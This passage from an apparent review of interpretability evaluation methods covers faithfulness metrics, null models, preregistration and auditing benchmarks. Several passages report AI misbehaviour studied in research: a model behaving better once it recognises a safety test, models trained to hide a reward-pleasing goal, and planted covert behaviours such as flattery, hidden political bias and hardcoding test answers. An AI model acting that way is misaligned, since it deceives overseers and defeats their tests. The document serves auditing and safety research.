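The lack of agreed metrics also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. Well-known groups get attention for whatever they find interesting, while an outsider with an unusual idea has no simple way to show that it works. A high score on a shared benchmark gives other researchers a reason to look at the idea, even if the benchmark is a poor guide to whether the idea is right. But once there is a benchmark, people may keep refining whatever already scores well, as developers of topic models did with a coherence score that they had stopped checking against human judgement.

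### Hypotheses that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos worry more about intuition than about metrics. They accept that research starts from intuition but want researchers to be most sceptical of the results that feel most intuitive.

One of their examples concerns images of random noise. To put numbers on it, suppose each of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 image varies independently around grey, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Grey is the most probable value for every pixel, so the most probable single image is plain grey. But the typical distance between a noise image and plain grey is

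√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √10,000 = 100

and practically no noise image comes close to it. If a neuron responds to this kind of static, software that generates its "ideal" input may draw a grey square. A person who inspected the square would get entirely the wrong idea of what activates the neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos's remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, preferably with numbers. They show how to strengthen a claim about neurons that respond selectively to some feature:

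- "Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function" is untestable, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable, but such neurons could exist without mattering.
- "If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy" is a claim about causes.
- The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also states a rival hypothesis. If the network relies more on mixtures of neurons, ablating a mixture that represents curves should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

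The table suggests that the rival hypothesis is essential. The coset explanation of the permutation networks made several predictions that could have failed, and all came true. The learned direction in GPT-2 small also worked on sentences it was not trained on. Both would have met the standard of the third hypothesis. Doubts arose when researchers ran the same experiments on a system for which the explanation was false and got the same results.

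Metrics require judgement too. Integrated gradients seemed insensitive to a network's weights when researchers compared absolute values, but not when they kept the signs. The scores for the tanh SAEs were precise but didn't measure readability.

### Letting a practical task decide

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind prefers to ask whether an explanation helps anyone do something. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends measuring progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher that the goal was closer.

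The team draws partly on its own experience with SAEs, which it spent much of 2024 working on. It thinks it would have progressed faster if it had not judged them by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew what to conclude when the error fell without reaching zero. The team learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were more useful for discovering things researchers were not looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

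Another example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, SAEs did no better, and the researchers understood little of what happened inside the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a core difficulty with such experiments is verifying that the steering removed the model's awareness of the test and did not cause the bad behaviour as a side effect.

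Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison of this kind. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using the published labels of SAE latents, and set two tasks. In detection, a method had to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In steering, the method had to make the model work the concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

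3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. These are some of the average results:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
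| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept in training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering, but methods that did well on one task did not always do well on the other. The linear probe was among the best at detection but steered worse than the SAEs. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the latents chosen this way, so a high detection score may not require anything more abstract than vocabulary.

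Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels explained part of the SAEs' failure. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) by labelling latents with tags from posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each forum, they kept up to 50 of the best matches between a latent and a tag. Steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA on several forums, although prompting remained better.

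The new labels explain only part of the improvement. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even under their old labels, and 100 random latents with the old labels did about as badly as *AxBench* had reported. The two results are compatible because an SAE can contain some very good steering directions even if a typical latent with its published label steers poorly.

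Jørgensen and Hansen read the steered answers and found several that matched the intended topic, or nearly did, but had received a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students rated some answers more generously than the language model did, but there was no clear evidence that the model's ratings favoured one method over another. The ranking of the methods may well be right even though some individual scores are wrong.

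Google DeepMind also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions and fail on real deception. Other critics object to the whole approach. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replies that most progress comes from more modest steps. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks researchers should decide whether they want to understand the model or improve the metric.

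The table gives some support to that last distinction. A practical task would have helped with the latents from random networks, which were worse than latents from trained networks at picking out properties such as a person's profession. It would not have exposed the learned direction in GPT-2 small, because someone who only wants to change the model's answer can use a pathway that is normally dormant. Google DeepMind partly answers this by arguing that a task can itself test understanding. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and have another group try to discover it, or a researcher can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

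### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

Faithfulness metrics can disagree with people, and they often contradict one another too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, attribute this to ambiguity in what an explanation claims. A highlighted word in a heatmap may mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word alone would be enough to produce the prediction. Two accurate metrics can therefore disagree because they test different claims.

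Suppose a network estimates the probability that a hotel review is negative from three words: "filthy" (a), "disgusting" (b) and "refund" (c).

score = 0.2 + 0.5 × [a or b] + 0.2 × c

The term in brackets is 1 if the review contains "filthy", "disgusting" or both. A review with all three words scores 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. An explanation does well on sufficiency if keeping only its words lowers the score by a small amount, and on comprehensiveness if removing them lowers it by a large amount.

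| Words in the explanation | Drop when only these words remain | Drop when these words are gone |
|---|---|---|
| "filthy" | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| "refund" | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| "filthy" and "refund" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| "filthy" and "disgusting" | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

Among single words, "filthy" ranks highest on sufficiency and "refund" ranks highest on comprehensiveness. The metrics also disagree about pairs, with "filthy" and "refund" ranking highest on sufficiency, and "filthy" and "disgusting" on comprehensiveness. A third metric, infidelity, tests whether the importance assigned to each word predicts how the score changes when the input changes. When words are deleted one at a time, the best possible explanation by this metric assigns 0.2 to "refund" and zero to "filthy" and "disgusting", even though those two words account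 for the largest part of the score.

Redundancy causes the problem in this example, as it does in real networks. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers, so the name movers would seem unimportant in a test that removes components, but would seem to contribute a lot in a test that keeps only the circuit.

Shanklin and colleagues break each metric down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They reconstruct eight published metrics this way and argue that the metrics disagree mostly because researchers want to know different things, not because of errors in measuring the same thing. Their account covers heatmaps and lists of important inputs but not circuits, though circuit rankings also depend on a choice of comparison, namely which signals replace the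 rest of the model.

They think the purpose of an explanation should guide these choices, and test this on US credit decisions, where a lender must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One proposed method assigns half of the joint effect, 2, to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. The notice would give an applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly no reason to check it.

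If the notice is supposed to help people find errors, this is a reason not to split the effect. But measuring each factor alone fails in the opposite case, where either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, so fixing just one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports comparing applicants with someone near the approval threshold, but does not determine how to treat joint effects.

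Some conflicts between metrics come from measurement error rather than from differences in purpose. When researchers used the structural similarity index to test whether saliency maps were sensitive to the weights, it gave noisy maps better scores, though nobody wanted to favor noise.

### Whether better scores mean more helpful explanations

If explanations are meant to help people, one might expect the best-scoring ones to help most. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 non-experts to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or three similar training images.

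On ImageNet photographs, including some altered to fool the classifier, people who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 72.4% of the time. Those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 72.6% of the time, and a control group was right 72.1% of the time with heatmaps that mark the most eye-catching object and are made without using the classifier. Similar training images helped more, with 76.1% accuracy. But on dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, the training images lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, and one type of heatmap lowered it to 56.7%.

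Three common scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with how well people did. All three check whether the heatmap overlaps a box that a person drew around the object, so they measure agreement with human expectations rather than faithfulness. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises treating human explanations as the ground truth. Such a score is a kind of inspection expressed as a number, and it would penalise a correct heatmap for a network that recognises fish by the fishermen's fingers.

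Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did examine faithfulness metrics, in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied photographs together with a network's predictions and heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for new photographs without any heatmaps. This design measures what people have learned about the network, whether or not they liked the explanations. The researchers divided participants' accuracy by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped:

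| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | ImageNet photographs, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, and a coarse Grad-CAM map made this easy to see. In the third task, no method helped. Grad-CAM was the best in one task and the worst in another, so no fixed ranking of methods could have predicted its usefulness in all three.

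Colin and colleagues report that none of the faithfulness metrics predicted when heatmaps would help. Measures of how complex a heatmap was, or how hard it was to tell what it highlighted, predicted failures better. The study compared only six methods, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship between faithfulness and usefulness. The result also doesn't prove that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to anyone trying to predict its answers. It is safer to conclude that researchers have to measure faithfulness and usefulness separately.

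### Matching the evidence to the claim

How far to trust inspection depends on the claim. Inspection can show that a pattern exists if the pattern has only one possible source. Regularities in a network's weights are likely to meet this condition, but heatmaps and lists of top examples also contain structure from the input. People are the right judges of whether people can read something, so Anthropic's team could reject its tanh SAEs by looking at them. Even then, readers need to know the subject, as the topic about mushroom spores showed. Inspection is also a good way to notice that a metric has gone wrong, as Jørgensen and Hansen did when they read the steered answers.

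Showing that a neuron or latent responds to a concept requires measurement, but not an intervention. The measurements have to cover the unit's weaker activations, text that contains the concept but doesn't activate the unit, and more than one dataset. Passing these tests is still little evidence of how the unit affects the model, because the best detectors in *AxBench* steered poorly.

Claims about what a network uses need to be tested with an intervention, and the intervention should match the claim. Removing a component tests whether the network needs it, and keeping only that component tests whether it is enough. If the results conflict, redundancy is a likely reason, and the conflict is worth reporting. A successful intervention is much stronger evidence if the same procedure fails on a random network or on a task where the explanation is impossible.

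A metric that worked for one method may not work for the next, as happened with SAEs and topic models. A surprising improvement in the score after a change of method is a reason to look at the outputs again before trusting the score.

When nobody has validated either the person inspecting the results or the metric for the case at hand, researchers can build a case with a known answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment that gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Nothing else distinguished the two groups, so a model that reached over 97% accuracy had to be using the articles. They made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the model's attention, barely more than if attention had been spread evenly over the words. Attention weights failed to reveal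 a very obvious cue, which is a good reason not to rely on them for a subtle one in that kind of model. Passing the test would have been weaker evidence, because natural cues are rarely so simple. If researchers can't build such a case, they can still report what they observed, for instance that these twenty passages share a theme or that this patch changed these answers, and leave open what it means for the network.

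## Procedures that guard against misreading, and the evidence that they work

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to follow the photographs. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately and did not allow for some of them matching the photographs by chance.

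*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to AI, using a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many patterns in its activations for correlation with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual 5% significance threshold. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For a search through GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, that gives about 0.035%.

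That remedy doesn't help with the paper's other finding, that a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations could identify positive reviews better than chance. The classifier probably succeeded because random layers preserve information about the words.

### Four kinds of error and a way to report them

The paper distinguishes four kinds of error:

- Estimation error means that the result depends on luck, such as the sample of texts, the random seed or the number of things tested.
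- Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. If a network stores a concept along a curve, for instance, no single direction will describe it.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, a classifier can read a concept from the activations and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

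The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to zero:

| | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
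| Circuit with A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A alone and B alone, since they are the same size. Only setting the units by hand shows that the network uses both. A researcher who hasn't done this should report that either pathway is enough, rather than pick one. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

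The paper recommends that researchers report the following:

1. The behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error.
2. How much error the best explanation leaves.
3. Whether other explanations fit equally well.
4. How much the result varies with the seed, the data and the choices made in the analysis.
5. How the same method performs on null models.
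6. Whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternatives remain open.

A researcher could still choose a set-up that favours a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see the choice.

### Null models of different strength

Random guessing is the weakest null model. A network with random weights is stronger, because it has the same architecture and still passes on information about its input. A network that keeps its trained embeddings but has random weights elsewhere is stronger still. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a copy of the network from partway through training. They can use each null model to test a different explanation of where a result comes from.

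To turn the comparison into a statistical test, researchers run the method on many null models and calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of null models)

Twenty null models are enough for a p-value below 5%, since 1/21 is about 4.8%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to classifiers that read information from a network's layers. Classifiers for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but the test couldn't distinguish them at any layer from classifiers trained on 100 random versions of the model. BERT may still use sentiment, but this evidence can't show that training put it there. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. In Pythia-160M, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone explained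 about 45% of the variance, and about 38% was still explained after the embeddings passed through random blocks. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so the later layers had added something, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

Here is an invented example. A researcher writes a label for a latent, and a language model uses it to identify 62 of 100 texts that activate the latent. The best label for a latent from a random network identifies 55 of 100. The standard error of the gap is

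√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The gap is 7 points with a standard error of 7, which gives a 95% interval from about −7 to 21. Because the interval includes zero, the result does not show that the label beats the null model. If the true gap is 7 points, the researcher would need about 770 texts per label for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The best of several labels can score well by luck. If a researcher tried 20 labels that each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would typically score about 59 out of 100. To avoid this, the researcher can choose a label on one set of texts and score it on another. The test also needs texts that don't activate the latent, because the label "any text" would identify all 100 that do.

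Interpretations that beat a null model can still lack causal support, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found with SAEs trained on two Pythia models. The researchers linked each latent to the next word that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the link if the word was more than four times as common as usual. This test rejected all 16 null models. Ablating the most strongly linked latents then hurt the prediction of the linked word more than other predictions in 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for similarly active control latents. The links therefore contained real information, but more than half had no causal support. Some of those may still be right, since other latents can compensate for an ablated one.

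### What the other safeguards catch and miss

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, match common mistakes with precautions, such as random examples against cherry-picking and new kinds of data against explanations that hold only on familiar inputs. Every precaution leaves some errors undetected:

| Safeguard | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
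|---|---|---|
| Null models | A finding that appears even when there is nothing to find | A wrong explanation of something real |
| Predictions written down first | Choosing whichever metric or threshold looks best | A prediction that rival explanations also make |
| Random examples | Showing only the clearest cases | Rare but important cases, such as the few latents that are active very often |
| Blind labelling by several people | Labels that depend on what the labeller hopes to find | A mistake that all the labellers share |
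| Search for counterexamples | A label that is too broad or too narrow | Counterexamples that nobody thinks of |
| Data from other sources | A pattern peculiar to one dataset | A pathway that works on all the data but is normally dormant |
| Several metrics and kinds of ablation | A result that depends on one way of measuring | A fault that the metrics have in common |

Writing down predictions before seeing the results is called preregistration, and psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a language model keeps during training, shows how it can work in AI. The researchers saved every metric, threshold and predicted direction in a dated public record before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read it. They then listed each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. They had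 also named results that would count strongly against their account. Seven of these applied and two occurred, which readers of an ordinary paper might never have learned.

Preregistration can also cover checks that researchers add late. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares SAE latents with a random dictionary on 16 measurements. Before running the comparison, the researchers decided to keep the paper's title if the SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12, and to describe the contribution differently if the random dictionary came within noise of the SAE on at least 8. But preregistration doesn't fix a weak test. For example, writing down the coset explanation's predictions first would not have revealed that other algorithms make the same predictions.

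Blinding requires attention to detail. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in medical prediction models and asked a language model to find them. They set rules in advance for judging its reports. They also made sure the software it used revealed nothing about the planted flaws, even in error messages. Afterwards, they read every call the language model had made to that software.

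A good search for counterexamples changes one thing at a time. *Would this change your answer?* reports that Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The agent could therefore say that names suggesting a range misled the model, although this explains the model's behaviour and not the computation inside it.

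Testing on new data won't expose a false claim if the metric doesn't depend on that claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested proposed translations between the activations of two language models. The researchers accepted a translation if it reconstructed the second model's activations well or if the two sets of activations were similar overall. The similarity score doesn't depend on the translation, so this rule accepted 12 of 20 false translations on held-out data. An intervention test rejected them all. In this test, the researchers changed an activation in one model, translated the change into the other model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs.

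Ablation needs controls, because removing any part of a network may do damage. When Li and Subramani ablated a circuit, they also ablated a random set of other components with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. On Boolean logic problems, the circuits recurred across examples, but removing them did little more harm than removing the random components.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

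- Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to beat each other about equally often. A circuit passes if the data are compatible with its winning on 40–60% of prompts.
- Independence requires that, once the circuit is disabled, the remaining model's performance has no statistical relationship with the full model's.
- Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, measure the effect of removing a connection from them, and check that the circuit's own connections matter more.

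They applied the tests to two circuits that were known in advance and four that researchers had discovered:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object circuit does badly here even though it keeps 87% of the right name's lead. One reason is that the equivalence test counts how often the circuit falls short, not by how much, so a circuit that was always 1% weaker than the full model would fail. Failing the minimality test is more useful. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the circuit for comparing years, with little loss of faithfulness.

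Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and comparing years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. Disabling any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

The tests also have weaknesses. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear violation, so passing is easier with less data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. Results also depend on the replacement values used to disable components. When they used values from other prompts, disabling the whole model, oddly, sometimes did less damage than disabling the circuit alone, but this did not happen when they used zeros. Causal scrubbing and compact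 proofs test more of an explanation's details, but they are harder to apply.

### Tests with a known answer

The two built-in circuits came from Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the fraction of symbols in a sequence that are the letter x. Because researchers know exactly how such a network works, they can check the test as well as the explanation. Both circuits passed all three strict tests, which suggests that the tests don't reject every circuit. Artificial data with known features, which Korznikov and colleagues used, allows the same check for SAEs.

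Planting a flaw in an ordinary model is more realistic. In the medical study, the language model found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, although it could only query the 32 prediction models and see their answers. It also reported many other problems that the researchers checked and found did not exist. The unexpected relationships it reported held up in later patients no more often than those found by a simple statistical search. The 96% figure alone therefore makes the language model look much more reliable than it was.

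In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran such a test as a game. They trained a language model to please the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal investigated the model, and three discovered it. SAEs were among the tools they used. But a team can't play again once it knows the goal, which makes it hard to compare tools.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool:

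| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They succeeded because a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat alone. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. Honesty steering did harm partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

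SAEs helped little overall but sometimes gave a decisive clue. On one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE. In another case, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue that the model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A tool can therefore produce the right evidence and still fail because its reader doesn't form the right hypothesis.

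### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily others can find it. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training.

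*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this more closely with 61 small models. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The choice of method still greatly affected how well interpretability tools could detect the quirk. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

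The models had about a billion parameters and mild quirks, so the exact differences may not carry over to larger models. A high score on planted behaviours may also reflect a planting method that makes them easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measures of how realistic such models are, and finds that these measures correlate with how easily auditors could find the behaviour. The paper warns that developers could optimise too hard for these measures.

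Tests on natural behaviours support the doubt. *Would this change your answer?* asked AI agents to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all had helped to find planted behaviours.

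The researchers suggest this is because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a secret word, the word may stand out in its activations during an unrelated conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one led to the other. The study excluded interventions such as patching because these would come close to running the experiment that the agent had to predict, so its result applies only to tools that read activations.

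### Cost and room for exploration

Many of these checks take little money or computing time. A single investigation with edited prompts in *Would this change your answer?* cost $1–2, and cheaper models could do it for less than a tenth of that. Rotating a layer's activations at random, which is another kind of null model, needs no more than one run of the network. Null models for SAEs take more computation because each one requires training a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip for each SAE, so 20 null models of that size would take ten days. A few would be much better than none, even if they were too few for a formal test.

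A more serious objection is that preregistration could stifle exploration, since nobody can make predictions about a concept that doesn't exist yet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts hypothesis-generating work. Lan and colleagues also want guidelines to set only minimum requirements and to change as the field learns. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

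The objection is a good reason not to require preregistration for everything, but it is much weaker against preregistering the test that follows a discovery. Exploration becomes misleading when a paper presents the pattern that suggested a hypothesis as if it were also a test of that hypothesis. To avoid this, a researcher can explore one part of the data freely, write down the resulting hypothesis and test it on the rest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train SAEs, 20% to interpret latents and 20% to test the interpretations.

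### How often researchers take these precautions

There seems to be no representative count for papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest is an audit in *Position* by Lin and Liu (2026), who chose ten well-known papers from 2023 and 2024. They checked whether each paper stated the assumptions behind its causal claims, for example that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. By Lin and Liu's criteria, none included a full test that could have refuted its claims, though three included partial ones. Five treated a good score on a metric as support for a causal claim without explaining why.

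That verdict seems too harsh in places. One of the ten papers, the original study of the indirect-object circuit, did include a search for its explanation's worst failures. Lin and Liu chose the papers to illustrate their argument, so the figures can't be applied to the whole field.

In a second audit, two people independently classified 30 papers. Again they found no separate section on assumptions, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would hardly appear. They agreed 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but vague criteria could also cause it.

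Audits of this kind can also miss precautions that researchers took but didn't report, as *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) notes of its own review of five papers. Even a well-reported method wouldn't reveal every mistake. The same paper discloses two bugs in its own software that had changed its published numbers. One affected the random selection of latents, so that changing one latent in the starting list produced an almost entirely different sample.
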